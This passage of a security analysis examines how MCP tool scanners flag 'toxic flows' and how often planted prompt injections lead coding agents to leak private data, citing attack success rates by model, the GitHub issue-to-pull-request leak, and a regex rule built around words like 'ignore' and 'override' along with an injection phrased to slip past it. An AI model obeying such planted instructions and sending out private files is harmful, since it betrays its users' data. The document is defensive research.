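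The reviewers have good reasons to be strict. An and colleagues classified 37.66% of the tools in MCPZoo as having high-risk capabilities such as running commands, changing files or sending data out, and people install the tools for these capabilities. If an alert counted as correct whenever a capability existed, a scanner could reach near-perfect precision by listing what each tool does, without helping anyone decide which server to worry about. A strict test also saves readers time, because someone has to investigate each alert.

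For toxic flows, though, the strict test has a serious flaw. In Milanta and Beurer-Kellner's GitHub demonstration, the model moved private text from one tool to another. A reviewer who traced data through the server's source code would find no link between the tool that reads a private file and the tool that opens a pull request. If the same reviewer ran the server with a placeholder instead of a real account, no private data would appear. The reviewer would have to mark the flow "unverifiable", even though the demonstration showed that the attack works. An and colleagues do not explain how their reviewers treated flows that pass through the model, so it is unclear whether they would have counted this path as reachable.

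A different weakness of the exposure test is that it can still count a warning as correct after a developer has acted on it. Turning on GitHub's Lockdown mode closes the path from a stranger's issue but doesn't change the tools' roles, so the TF001 warning remains correct by the exposure test. The developer therefore can't use the warning to check whether the remedy worked.

Three cases from earlier sections show where the tests differ. The last column applies if the agent's user has approved all tool calls in advance.

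| Case | Reviewers' strict test | Exposure test | Can a stranger's public issue cause a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_report` only saves a file to the developer's disk, but the scanner labels it a public sink | False | False | No |
| GitHub's server, with Lockdown mode on | False or unverifiable | Correct | No |
| GitHub's server, set up as in the May 2025 demonstration | Unverifiable, unless a flow through the model counts | Correct | Yes |

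The tests agree on the wrong label. The exposure test is wrong for developers who have turned on Lockdown mode, and the strict test may be wrong for those who have not. Neither test considers the developer's approval settings, which may determine whether the attack succeeds.

The dispute could change the 28% considerably. If all 56 unconfirmed Agent Scan alerts had correct labels and reviewers rejected them only because they wanted more than a capability, the exposure test would raise precision to 100%. That is very unlikely, because An and colleagues also describe plain misreadings, such as scanners that report a credential leak merely because a tool has an input field called "token". Even a defender of exposure warnings has to count such alerts as false positives. An and colleagues publish totals but not the reason for each rejection, so it is unknown how many of the 56 the exposure test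 would accept.

Each test covers less than a developer needs to know. The exposure test checks only whether the labels are right. The Fudan test checks whether a single server shows a problem without its user's accounts or the other servers it would run with. To find out whether a flagged path is exploitable in a real configuration, someone has to connect the servers, give them access to private data, plant an instruction where an outsider could write it, and see what the agent does.

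## How often can a correctly labelled path be exploited?

*Parasites in the Toolchain*, a paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and elsewhere, tested ten paths built from popular MCP tools, with instructions planted where one of the tools would read them. An agent allowed to act without asking for approval leaked private data in 36 of 100 trials, and nine of the ten paths leaked at least once.

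Some 2026 models are much harder to trick. In July, Anthropic reported that single attacks from a fixed test set succeeded against its Claude Opus 5 model 0.2% of the time. The chance that a particular flagged path will leak also depends on the developer's tasks, accounts and approval settings, so the 0.2% figure doesn't measure it.

### Five conditions

An attack on a data leak flow (TF001) succeeds only if five things happen:

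- *W*: the attacker writes text somewhere the untrusted-content tool can reach.
- *R*: the agent reads that text during some task.
- *O*: the model obeys the text and does not treat it as mere data.
- *D*: the private-data tool runs and returns something private.
- *S*: the sink runs, with no refusal from the model, the host program or the user.

The chance of a leak is the product of five probabilities, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

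P(leak) = P(*W*) × P(*R* | *W*) × P(*O* | *W*, *R*) × P(*D* | *W*, *R*, *O*) × P(*S* | *W*, *R*, *O*, *D*)

This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds even if the conditions affect one another. Each factor has to come from runs in which the earlier conditions held. For example, runs in which the model never received the planted text don't show how often it obeys that text.

| Condition | What decides it | What a configuration scan shows |
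|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes the text (*W*) | Who may post to the source, and any filter on their posts | That the tool reads outside content |
| Agent reads it (*R*) | The user's tasks, and how much text the agent takes in | Nothing |
| Model obeys (*O*) | The model, the agent program and the wording of the attack | At most, which agent program is installed |
| Private read works (*D*) | The account's permissions, approval settings and stored data | That a tool for reading private data exists |
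| Sink runs (*S*) | Approval settings, network limits and permitted recipients | That a tool for sending data exists |

A correct label therefore rules out one reason why a factor might be zero, but doesn't show how large the factor is. Suppose a stranger has posted a malicious issue, the agent reads it on half of its working days, the model obeys 2% of the time, the private read always works, and the user lets 40% of sends through. The chance of a leak on a given working day is 1 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.4%. If the developer turns on GitHub's Lockdown mode, which hides strangers' posts from the agent, the chance of a leak through this path drops to zero whichever model the agent uses.

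Most published attack tests fix some of these factors in advance. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them, ran one such test for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It collected 85 recordings of coding and personal agents and placed its attacks only where arbitrary outsiders could plausibly write. It then replayed each recording from the moment the agent encountered the planted text. The placement is realistic, but the agent always reads the text, so the test does not measure how often an agent would come across it.

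### How MCP-SEC labels and checks tools

MCP-SEC, a framework for finding usable tools, collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers. A language model read the names, descriptions and input schemas of all the tools on a server together and gave each tool any of three labels: external ingestion, privacy access and network access. These correspond closely to untrusted-content tools, private-data tools and public sinks. Three reviewers then checked the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote.

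The model's labels had a precision of 85.5% and a recall of 98.0% against the reviewers' decisions. The reviewers saw the model's summary and reasoning as they worked, so they may have agreed with it more often than if they had only the description.

A path needs three correct labels, so precision for a path is lower than precision for a single label. The model's precision was 86.5% for external ingestion, 85.4% for privacy access and 81.1% for network access. If errors in the three labels were independent, all three would be right on about 60% of flagged paths (0.865 × 0.854 × 0.811), and the model would find about 95% of real paths. Agent Scan uses a different labeller, and nobody outside Snyk appears to have measured its accuracy in this way.

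MCP-SEC next checked whether the tools worked as labelled. It prompted the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to use each risky tool by name. Where possible, the researchers supplied fake secrets and marked text that they could recognise later. A language model judged the chat logs, and three reviewers checked its judgements. The test confirmed 1,062 of the 5,666 tools labelled as risky, or 8.7% of the whole collection. The confirmed tools did what their labels described when asked, so the 8.7% is not a rate of successful attacks.

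About 30% of the servers needed account tokens that were hard to obtain, and others needed databases or desktop programs, so the drop from 5,666 to 1,062 does not mean that four in five labels were wrong. As in MCPZoo, the test probably left out many of the tools that read real private accounts.

Of the confirmed tools, 487 bring in outside text, 406 read private data and 190 send data out, with some in more than one group. Only two of the 1,360 servers had all three abilities. Agent Scan reported TF001 on almost 20% of the servers it analysed in MCPZoo. The collections differ, and a server without working credentials could not pass MCP-SEC's live check, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many single-server TF001 warnings would not be confirmed if someone tried to use the tools.

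### Ten paths, ten trials each

For the end-to-end test, the researchers chose popular tools of each kind. They made nine paths by randomly combining tools from different servers and took the tenth from a single Microsoft 365 server. In each trial, a user made a routine request in Cursor, such as fetching a web page, and the page contained the planted instructions. A trial counted as a success only if the private data reached the intended recipient.

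| Reads the planted text | Reads private data | Sends it out | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Local files | Gmail | 8 of 10 |
| GitMCP | Environment variables | Slack | 2 of 10 |
| Playwright | Desktop Commander settings | Notion | 7 of 10 |
| HAL | Excel file | Feishu document | 6 of 10 |
| Gmail | Desktop Commander history | MCP-Proxy issue | 3 of 10 |
| Web Fetcher | Slack history | Instantly campaign | 4 of 10 |
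| Web Research | SQL database | Linear issue | 1 of 10 |
| Bright Data | Monday.com board | Discogs folder | 0 of 10 |
| FireCrawl | Linear projects | Monday.com item | 2 of 10 |
| Microsoft 365 mail | Microsoft 365 mail | Microsoft 365 mail | 3 of 10 |

The planted text reached the model in every trial, and Cursor ran every tool call automatically. The 36% therefore estimates the last three factors in the product combined, leaving user approval out of the last one. For some paths, it also assumes that the attacker can read the sink. If an agent writes stolen data into a Linear issue or a Monday.com item, an outsider needs access to that workspace to read it.

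The researchers attribute the differences between paths to how closely the tools' functions are related. The path that always failed combined a web scraper, a work planner and a catalogue of record collections, and the model had little reason to move from one to the next. This explanation is plausible, but the table does not support it well, because the Microsoft 365 path used three closely related email tools and succeeded in only 3 of 10 trials. With ten trials per path, many of the differences could be chance.

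A second experiment tested one path, from Fetch through local files to Gmail, with different models in five agent programs. It used three styles of planted text and five trials for each combination. Adding up the results gives 45 successes in 60 trials for DeepSeek R1 and 53 in 75 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but none in 75 for either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The study concludes that a model behaves similarly in different agent programs, but GPT-4.1 is an exception. It leaked data in 9 of 15 trials in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in only 3 of 60 trials across the other four programs. Testing the same model on the same path can therefore mislead if the tester uses a different agent program from the developer.

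The paper also gives a rough estimate of how many people approve everything in advance, citing Anthropic's published usage statistics. About 20% of new users enable full auto-approval, rising to over 40% with experience. For those users, the approval step in the last factor disappears, so the 36% test is closer to their situation. The paper treats confirmation as a constraint that varies between deployments, because it does not remove the path and at least one known vulnerability lets attackers bypass it.

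### Other tests of attacks across tools

*Les Dissonances* (Li and Liao, 2025) studies attacks that divert an agent from its task and then collect private information from its tools (cross-tool harvesting) or corrupt that information (polluting). Its scanner, Chord, tests running tools and found 75% of 66 real tools from the LangChain and LlamaIndex frameworks vulnerable. That figure is the share of tools an attack can involve, so it is closer to MCP-SEC's count of usable tools than to a success rate for paths.

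*MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) used a stricter measure. It counted an attack as successful only if a program checking the record of tool calls found a violation, such as private text arriving at the attacker's address, and could link it to the malicious input. Attacks succeeded in 31.9% of 2,579 runs across four models. They used poisoned tool descriptions, malicious servers, and images containing instructions, so in many runs the attacker controlled part of the configuration, whereas in the GitHub case the attacker controlled only an issue.

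Hao and Tan found that static information, including descriptions and schemas, was enough to detect some weaknesses, such as a recipient field that accepts any address. But they needed a record of an actual run to establish that data from one tool had reached another. They also found that attacks with several steps did not always succeed more often than simple ones, perhaps because each additional step can fail.

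### How often do 2026 models obey planted instructions?

Early attack success rates were close to 100%, but they are a poor guide to current models. SecurityWeek reports, for example, that one automated attack in an email scenario worked 99.8% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports a much larger test, a public competition held by Gray Swan in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and operating a computer through its screen. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know so much, so the researchers treat the results as an upper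 bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. However, most attacks also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer, which made success harder than causing a leak alone.

Anthropic and OpenAI now report results on attacks drawn from Gray Swan's competitions. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models. It tested its own models without added safeguards, but tested rivals' models through their public services. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks and tested a version of Astra with safeguards on.

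| Model | Attacks in the set | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 1,130 | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,130 | Not given | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | Not given | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | Not given | 8.5% |

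The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra are not directly comparable because they come from different test sets. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20% on one and 27% on the other. Both sets are fixed, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still fail against new ones.

OpenAI also attacks its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it trained. The success rate of GPT-Red's indirect injections fell from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% against Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages count successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in real use.

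Independent benchmarks find higher rates. The *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded 9.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own agent framework and 66.2% against GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's. Some of the most effective attacks changed the recipient of an email the agent was handling, which requires less of the model than completing a whole toxic flow. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs according to a language-model judge and 15.4% according to fixed checks.

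More capable models were not always safer. In *INFUSE*, the rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 but 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. A low rate can also come from a limitation unrelated to security. In the DTap tests, the open model OSS-120B did better than several GPT models partly because it could take in less text and missed some of the planted instructions. Of the five conditions, the one that often failed was the agent reading the text, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model would have obeyed it.

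A scanner may label chat, email and Gist readers alike as untrusted-content tools, but their risk also depends on where the attacker writes. In *LivePI* (2026), instructions in a group chat worked on every model tested, while instructions in email worked 2% to 20% of the time. Instructions in a Gist, a text file shared through GitHub, never worked on four models and worked 20% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

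The same model can also resist attacks well in one kind of task and badly in another. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in a coding test but 29.7% in a browser test. When Anthropic turned on auto mode, which checks incoming text and blocks dangerous tool calls, none of the 1,290 browser attempts succeeded. A weak model behind a good filter may therefore be safer than a stronger model alone.

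### What repetition does to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 2% and *n* = 50, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If one developer's agent reads 50 planted issues over a few months, that developer has a 64% chance of a leak. If 50 developers' agents each read one issue, there is a 64% chance that someone's data leaks, but each developer's own chance is 2%. The second case takes an attacker little effort, since a single public issue or web page can reach every agent that opens it.

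Attempts in real tests are not independent. The table below compares the formula with measured results for four models. The two older results come from VentureBeat's coverage of Claude Opus 4.6 and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
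| GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,130 attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula's estimate is too high each time, probably because some scenarios are easier to exploit than others. In the Opus 5 coding test, 27 of the 40 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts, and the other 13 accounted for about 45 successes.

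Applying the average success rate to every path overstates how many paths will leak if the rates differ between paths and stay constant over time. Suppose the model obeys an injected instruction 20% of the time on one of ten paths and never on the other nine, for an average of 2% per attempt. After 50 attempts on each path, the weak path has almost certainly leaked, so 10% of paths have leaked. Using the 2% average for every path would give 64%.

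However, an attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts would be more likely to work. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. For example, a stranger who posts an issue may never learn why the attack failed.

### Low rates and failed tests

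A warning about a path where attacks succeed 0.2% of the time is not false, because the path can still be exploited. But if this definition treats every failed attack alike, it makes almost every warning true, because no test can prove that a model will never obey an attacker. Failed attacks differ in that a model that resists one attack may obey the next, while Lockdown mode will stop every attempt of the same kind while it is on.

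The model's resistance can also change while the list of tools stays the same. When a developer switches from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-5.6 Luna, the success rate of the same attacks within 15 attempts rises from 2.0% to 43.9%, but the toxic-flow warning doesn't change. Some programs, like Cursor in its default mode, choose the model automatically. If a model's resistance were enough to make a warning false, the warning could therefore become true again without the developer doing anything. A low success rate is a good reason to deal with the warning later, especially if little private data is at stake.

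Failed attacks are also weak evidence that a path is safe. The path from Bright Data to Discogs leaked in none of its ten trials, but with 95% confidence this rules out only success rates above about 26%. Ruling out a rate of 2% with the same confidence would take 149 failures in a row. In the 13 coding scenarios where attacks on Opus 5 did succeed, they worked on about 1.7% of attempts on average, so ten attempts on one of those scenarios would all fail at least 84% of the time. A determined attacker may also have better attacks than the tester.

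The meaning of a failed attack depends on where it stopped. If the model read the planted text and ignored it, the tester has learned only how one model responded to one attack. If the model obeyed but GitHub denied access to the private repository because the agent's token covered only public ones, a single run is enough to find a block on that path that doesn't depend on the model. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs the record of tool calls and their results as well as the agent's final answer.

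## Why are ordinary developer configurations flagged so often?

Developers connect tools to an agent so that it can read outside material, open their files and send results to other people. The data leak rule (TF001) checks for the same three abilities, so a useful setup is likely to trigger it even if nobody has made a mistake. Ten tools picked at random from the MCPZoo collection would together provide all three abilities about 49% of the time, and thirty tools would do so 91% of the time.

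Many of the flagged paths would not work as attacks. Scanners infer a tool's role from a short description and have no access to the account permissions and network limits that determine whether an attack could succeed. In the example configuration with 18 flagged paths, three ordinary settings leave only 2 open, but the scanner would still report all 18.

### Capability read as vulnerability

An and colleagues' breakdown of MCPZoo's alerts supports their view that scanners often mistake a tool's capabilities for flaws. Tools that read or send data over the network accounted for 74.91% of the reports in the Data Leakage category. The server's field of use and popularity mattered much less. Among servers with 5,000 or more GitHub stars, 97.66% were flagged by at least one scanner, compared with 96.27% of servers with none. If the alerts mostly reflected careless programming, well-known projects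 would probably be flagged less often, although they may also have more tools to flag.

Cankurt (2026) describes a typical case in *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*. Cankurt ran Cisco's scanner with its fixed text rules on 33 servers that run on the user's own machine. One of them, browser-devtools-mcp, lets an agent control a web browser. The scanner raised nine alerts about the server's 51 tools, mostly for running JavaScript, taking screenshots or opening pages. Cankurt rejected all nine because people install the server for these functions.

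Scanners that read source code make the same mistake. In getcommit.dev's *We Scanned 19 MCP Servers. Here's What We Found* (2026), the site's own scanner reported four high-severity findings against a server for running shell commands, which is the server's purpose. The article notes that a tool for querying databases doesn't have an SQL injection flaw just because it accepts SQL.

This distinction is hard to apply consistently. Cankurt counted one alert about Desktop Commander, a server that gives agents access to the user's computer, as genuine because its search tool could find SSH keys and cloud credentials. But searching files is that tool's purpose, just as taking screenshots is the browser tool's. The two tools differ in how much harm an attacker could do, which depends on what is on the disk and which other tools the agent has. A toxic-flow rule takes the other tools into account,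 so it is more informative than a warning about a single tool. But it still reports only capabilities, and most working setups have them.

### How quickly the three roles appear

An and colleagues used a language model to assign each of about 370,000 tools to one of seven categories. Two researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 96%. Three categories roughly match the roles in TF001. Remote reading, such as fetching web pages, covers 47.21% of tools and corresponds to untrusted content. Local reading, such as opening files or capturing the screen, covers 7.76% and corresponds to private data. Outbound transfer, such as sending emails or uploading files, covers 21.03% and corresponds to public sinks.

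Suppose a developer's *n* tools are independent draws from this collection, and call the three shares *a*, *b* and *c*. The chance that all three roles are present is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ − (1 − *b*)ⁿ − (1 − *c*)ⁿ + (1 − *a* − *b*)ⁿ + (1 − *a* − *c*)ⁿ + (1 − *b* − *c*)ⁿ − (1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)ⁿ.

The first three subtractions remove the setups that lack one of the roles, and the remaining terms correct for setups that lack more than one. With ten tools, 0.2% of setups have no remote reader, 44.6% have no local reader and 9.4% have no outbound tool. Adding back the 3.4% subtracted twice leaves 49% of setups with all three roles.

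The destructive flow (TF002) needs only two roles, so it appears sooner. In the last column, every tool that runs commands or changes local files counts as able to do something irreversible. Those tools make up 16.63% of the collection.

| Tools in the setup | All three data leak roles present | Both destructive roles present |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 56% |
| 10 | 49% | 84% |
| 20 | 79% | 97% |
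| 30 | 91% | Over 99% |

Thirty tools is not unusually many. Most servers in MCPZoo have fewer than ten, but popular ones can have many more. In a spring 2026 count, GitHub's server had 41 tools, a widely used Slack server had 12 and the web scraper Firecrawl had 14, so a developer who connected all three would have 67 tools.

The independence assumption is wrong, and it biases the percentages in both directions. Tools come in bundles, and ten search tools from one server add no more roles than one, so the percentages are too high for a given number of tools. But developers also choose servers that complement one another, and someone who writes code with an agent will almost always want it to read local files, which makes the percentages too low.

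The categories also match the roles only loosely. Some remote readers return only content that outsiders cannot write, and some outbound tools post where outsiders cannot look. But a tool that reads the user's email or private repositories probably counts as a remote reader in MCPZoo, although it supplies private data. If one in ten remote readers were such tools and were counted as private-data tools instead, the figure for ten tools would rise from 49% to 66%. The table shows how often a perfectly accurate labeller would find the components of a flow under these assumptions.

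### Labels drawn from descriptions alone

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that MCP's description field is free text, with no length limit and no machine-readable security information. A server's author has no standard way to state in that field who can write the content a tool returns, so the scanner has to guess from text meant to help the model choose a tool.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, explain why judging a program by its description alone leads to too many labels. Many different programs fit the same description. The paper calls a weakness *necessary* if every program that fits the description would have it, and *plausible* if at least one would. Their prototype reports plausible weaknesses to avoid missing real ones, and they expect a reviewer with access to the code to rule out the false ones later. A developer who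 runs a scanner may have neither the code nor the time to do that.

The prototype, MCPSEC, is unrelated to the MCP-SEC framework that *Parasites in the Toolchain* describes. It looks for tools that could carry an attacker's instructions to the model, which is close to the definition of an untrusted-content tool. It flagged 143 of 177 tools on 20 popular servers, and the researchers confirmed 94 of these with working demonstrations. The other 49 include tools that they could not safely test, so the share of wrong flags could be anywhere from zero to 34%. A simpler method, in which a language model reviewed its own first answer, flagged 98 tools and found 81 of the confirmed ones. MCPSEC therefore flagged 45 more tools to find 13 more confirmed ones. That trade-off may suit a security researcher, but if a toxic-flow scanner makes the same choice for all three roles, the extra flags multiply.

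Descriptions also give little information about the form of a tool's output. Zhang and colleagues contrast a tool that returns an account balance with one that returns the text of issue comments. Both bring in outside data, but an attacker can't write instructions in a number. MCPSEC rates the form of the output separately. A scanner that checks only whether the data come from outside would label both tools as sources of untrusted content.

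A single word can cause an error. An and colleagues inspected the running server and found that the input field named "token" was only a placeholder and that the tool read no sensitive data. A toxic-flow scanner misled by such a name would treat the tool as a private-data tool and combine it with every source-sink pair, adding 2 × 3 = 6 paths in the 18-path example.

Even a fairly accurate labeller makes many mistakes when a warning depends on three labels. The language model in *Parasites in the Toolchain* had an overall precision of 85.5%. If errors are independent, three labels are all right with probability

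0.855³ ≈ 0.63.

The previous section used the separate precision of each kind of label to show that 60% of flagged paths would have the right labels. In a scan that flags 18 paths, that is about 11 on average. The configuration has eight labels, because `fetch_url` has two, and the chance that all eight are right is 0.855⁸, or 29%, so most scans of this size would contain at least one wrong label.

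Dropping description-only scanning is not an easy remedy, because descriptions may be the only evidence an outsider has about some servers. Zhang and colleagues found that 3,007 of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry (16%) declared a remote address but provided neither a package nor a link to source code.

### Tools that fit every role

Some tools are so general that several labels are correct at once. *Parasites in the Toolchain* describes one called `execute-command`, which runs whatever command the agent gives it. The agent can use it to download a web page that contains an attacker's instructions, to print a settings file that holds API keys, and to upload the keys to the attacker's site. Only two of the 1,062 tools that passed the study's live test had all three of these roles, and `execute-command` was one of them.

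Adding a tool like this to the example configuration raises the number of untrusted-content tools from 2 to 3, private-data tools from 3 to 4, and public sinks from 3 to 4. The scanner would then flag 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 paths instead of 18, including one that uses only the shell. A developer who sees 48 paths essentially has to decide only whether the agent needs an unrestricted shell.

Shell tools also make the earlier table an underestimate, because the data leak calculation leaves them out. MCPZoo puts them in a separate category, command and script execution, which covers 6.72% of tools. If each tool in this category filled all three roles, the chance that a ten-tool setup has a data leak flow would rise from 49% to 76%. That is an upper estimate, since the category includes tools that only query a database.

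Browser and file tools can also have more than one role. A browser in which the user is logged in can read pages that strangers wrote, open the user's email and submit a form on another site. Zhang and colleagues treat a file as attacker-controlled if an outsider could have influenced it before it reached the machine, for instance as part of a cloned repository or an installed package. On that view, `read_file` brings in untrusted content as well as private data, and the example configuration has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 paths. A developer who often opens other people's code should probably accept that label, but the nine extra paths are noise for someone who works only on their own files.

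### Settings the scanner cannot see

Even when every label is a fair reading of the tool's description, a setting elsewhere can block the path. Take the original configuration with seven tools and 18 paths, and suppose the developer has done three things:

- The GitHub token grants access only to public repositories, so `get_file_contents` can't return private code.
- The team chat is a Slack workspace that admits no outsiders, so `post_message` can't deliver anything to an attacker there.
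- The web fetcher contacts only a short list of trusted domains, where outsiders can neither write pages nor read the server's logs. `fetch_url` is then neither a source of untrusted content nor a public sink.

| Settings in force | Untrusted content × private data × public sinks | Open paths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 3 × 3 | 18 |
| Token for public repositories only | 2 × 2 × 3 | 12 |
| Also a closed Slack workspace | 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 |
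| Also a trusted domain list | 1 × 2 × 1 | 2 |

The tools' names, descriptions and schemas may be identical in all four rows, so a scanner that relies on them would flag 18 paths each time. In the last row, 16 of the 18 warnings (89%) would be false positives because those paths are blocked.

Both remaining paths start with `get_issue` and end with `create_pull_request`, like the GitHub attack of May 2025, but the private data come from the developer's disk or the chat, so limiting the GitHub token doesn't block them. The developer could block both with GitHub's Lockdown mode.

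These numbers come from an invented configuration, and nobody has measured how many developers use such settings. But the same problem arises in audits of real servers. Cankurt ran a third scanner, mcp-audit, on ten remote servers, and it reported that seven required no authentication. Three of the seven did enforce authentication, but the scanner relied on their declared configurations, which listed none.

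The *Real-World Validation Report* (2026) from the makers of the AgentShield scanner describes a similar blind spot in scanning source code. The MCP project's reference filesystem server checks in one file that a requested path is allowed and opens the document in another. The scanner examined each file separately, so it found the code that opens documents but not the check. It raised 54 alerts about access to arbitrary files, and its makers judged all of them false.

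There is still a reasonable argument for reporting all 18 paths, because settings can change while the tools stay the same. Someone may invite a client into the Slack workspace, replace the GitHub token with a broader one, or add a site with a public comment section to the trusted list. A scanner that had dropped the blocked paths would then be wrong until its next scan, and would stay wrong if that scan couldn't read the settings. Adding a shell tool would also undo some of the protection, because an agent can use a shell to contact sites that `fetch_url` refuses. The number of unblocked paths would rise from two to 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. The full list is therefore useful for seeing what could go wrong if the settings changed, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker can do today.

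### Keyword rules

Keyword rules, such as Agent Scan's W001, rarely produce toxic-flow warnings themselves. But a single scan can print both keyword and toxic-flow warnings, and false alarms of one kind take up time the reader could spend on the other.

Eight of the 27 alerts in Cankurt's Cisco scan were for prompt injection, and all eight came from ordinary instructions about the order in which an agent should use a server's tools, such as "You MUST call this function first". The rule matches phrases that tell the reader to use a tool, which good descriptions often contain. Another rule matches words that suggest personal data, and it flagged a project management tool for returning a project's name. A third matches script tags, which enclose code in a web page, and it flagged a tool whose description says that it removes them.

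Decoy, which makes a scanner, corrects its own earlier report in *We tightened our scanner's regex*. Its first scan of the MCP project's reference servers had found four critical problems and one poisoned tool description, meaning one with hidden malicious instructions. The rule responsible matched a verb followed by words like "instructions", so it flagged schema text that told the agent to follow the instructions in a tool's description. Decoy rewrote the rule to require a word such as "ignore", "disregard", "override" or "forget", and the scan then found no critical problems or poisoned descriptions.

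An attacker can evade the narrower rule by avoiding those four words. *Parasites in the Toolchain* includes a sample injection worded as a polite request for any AI assistant that reads it to "perform a routine diagnostic" and then email a settings file. The injection appears in a social media post, but the same wording would work in a tool description. Decoy's rescan covered harmless servers, so it shows that the rule now raises fewer false alarms but not how many real attacks it would catch.

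### What the small audits measured

Four of the audits above give counts of findings on real servers, and each author has an interest in the result.

| Audit | Author's interest | What the scanner examined | Findings | Author's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentShield | Makes the scanner | Code of 7 reference servers | 170 | About 48 genuine, 90 false and 32 expected warnings about dependencies |
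| getcommit.dev | Built the scanner and promotes behavioural monitoring | Code of 19 repositories | 862 | Most false, with no exact count |
| Cankurt | Runs a site that reviews security tools | Tool descriptions on 33 servers, using Cisco's scanner | 27 | 6 genuine |
| Decoy | Makes the scanner | Tool descriptions and schemas on 4 reference servers | 27 | All worth fixing, none critical |

AgentShield estimated that about 53% of its findings were false positives. Teaching the scanner to follow checks between files then reduced the findings from 170 to 158, and excluding test files reduced them to 69. AgentShield counts only about one false positive among the 69, which seems too low because seven of them are filesystem alerts of two kinds that the same report had earlier judged entirely false. Most of the improvement came from suppressing findings in test files, and the scanner did not become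 much better at judging the remaining code.

Cankurt's figure of 6 genuine alerts out of 27 also depends on judgement. He calls an alert about a database query tool a false positive in one part of the article and a genuine concern in another, so the total could be 5. He also rejected ten alerts because they described what the tools were designed to do. If a reviewer accepted every accurate description of a capability, nine of those ten could count as correct, and precision would rise from 22% to 56%. The tenth, about a tool that removes script tags, would be a false positive by any standard.

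getcommit.dev found that a high score was a poor sign of danger. Eight repositories received the maximum of 100, and manual review found no critical vulnerability in the production code of any of them. The most serious flaw that the site confirmed, an SQL injection, was in a repository that scored 73. GitHub's own MCP server scored 0. The site describes it as clean, and as far as code defects go, that may be right. But it is also the server in the May 2025 attack, which needed no such defect. The low score also reflects the scanner's rules, which suit JavaScript and Python better than Go, the language GitHub used.

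Three of the audits covered the MCP project's reference servers, and their totals differed widely, as did those of the scanners in MCPZoo. AgentShield reported 170 findings, getcommit.dev 64 and Decoy 27. Decoy scanned only four of the servers, and the scanners search for different things, so the totals don't show which is most accurate.

Almost none of this evidence concerns combinations of tools. The exceptions are two scans that included "everything", a demonstration server that deliberately exposes a wide range of abilities. In Cankurt's audit, mcp-audit reported three toxic flows on it, including a file reader combined with a shell. Decoy found none within its set of four servers, which included "everything". The two scanners probably define a toxic flow differently.

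Decoy's result also depends on which servers it scanned together. The set included the filesystem server but not the reference fetch server, which retrieves web pages. A developer who connects both would get a TF001 warning that neither server would trigger by itself, because a web fetcher can be both the source and the sink.

Cankurt scanned every server separately, arguing that merging them into one large configuration would create toxic flows that no real user has. That is a sound precaution, but it means his audit, like MCPZoo's scans, missed flows across servers. Counting those flows would require a sample of actual developers' configurations, with their tokens, chat workspaces and domain lists.

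## When do people act on security warnings, and when do they ignore them?

Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of how developers respond to toxic-flow warnings, or to any other warnings from scanners of MCP servers or skills. The closest measurements concern the permission prompts coding agents show while they work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. About 86% approved it.

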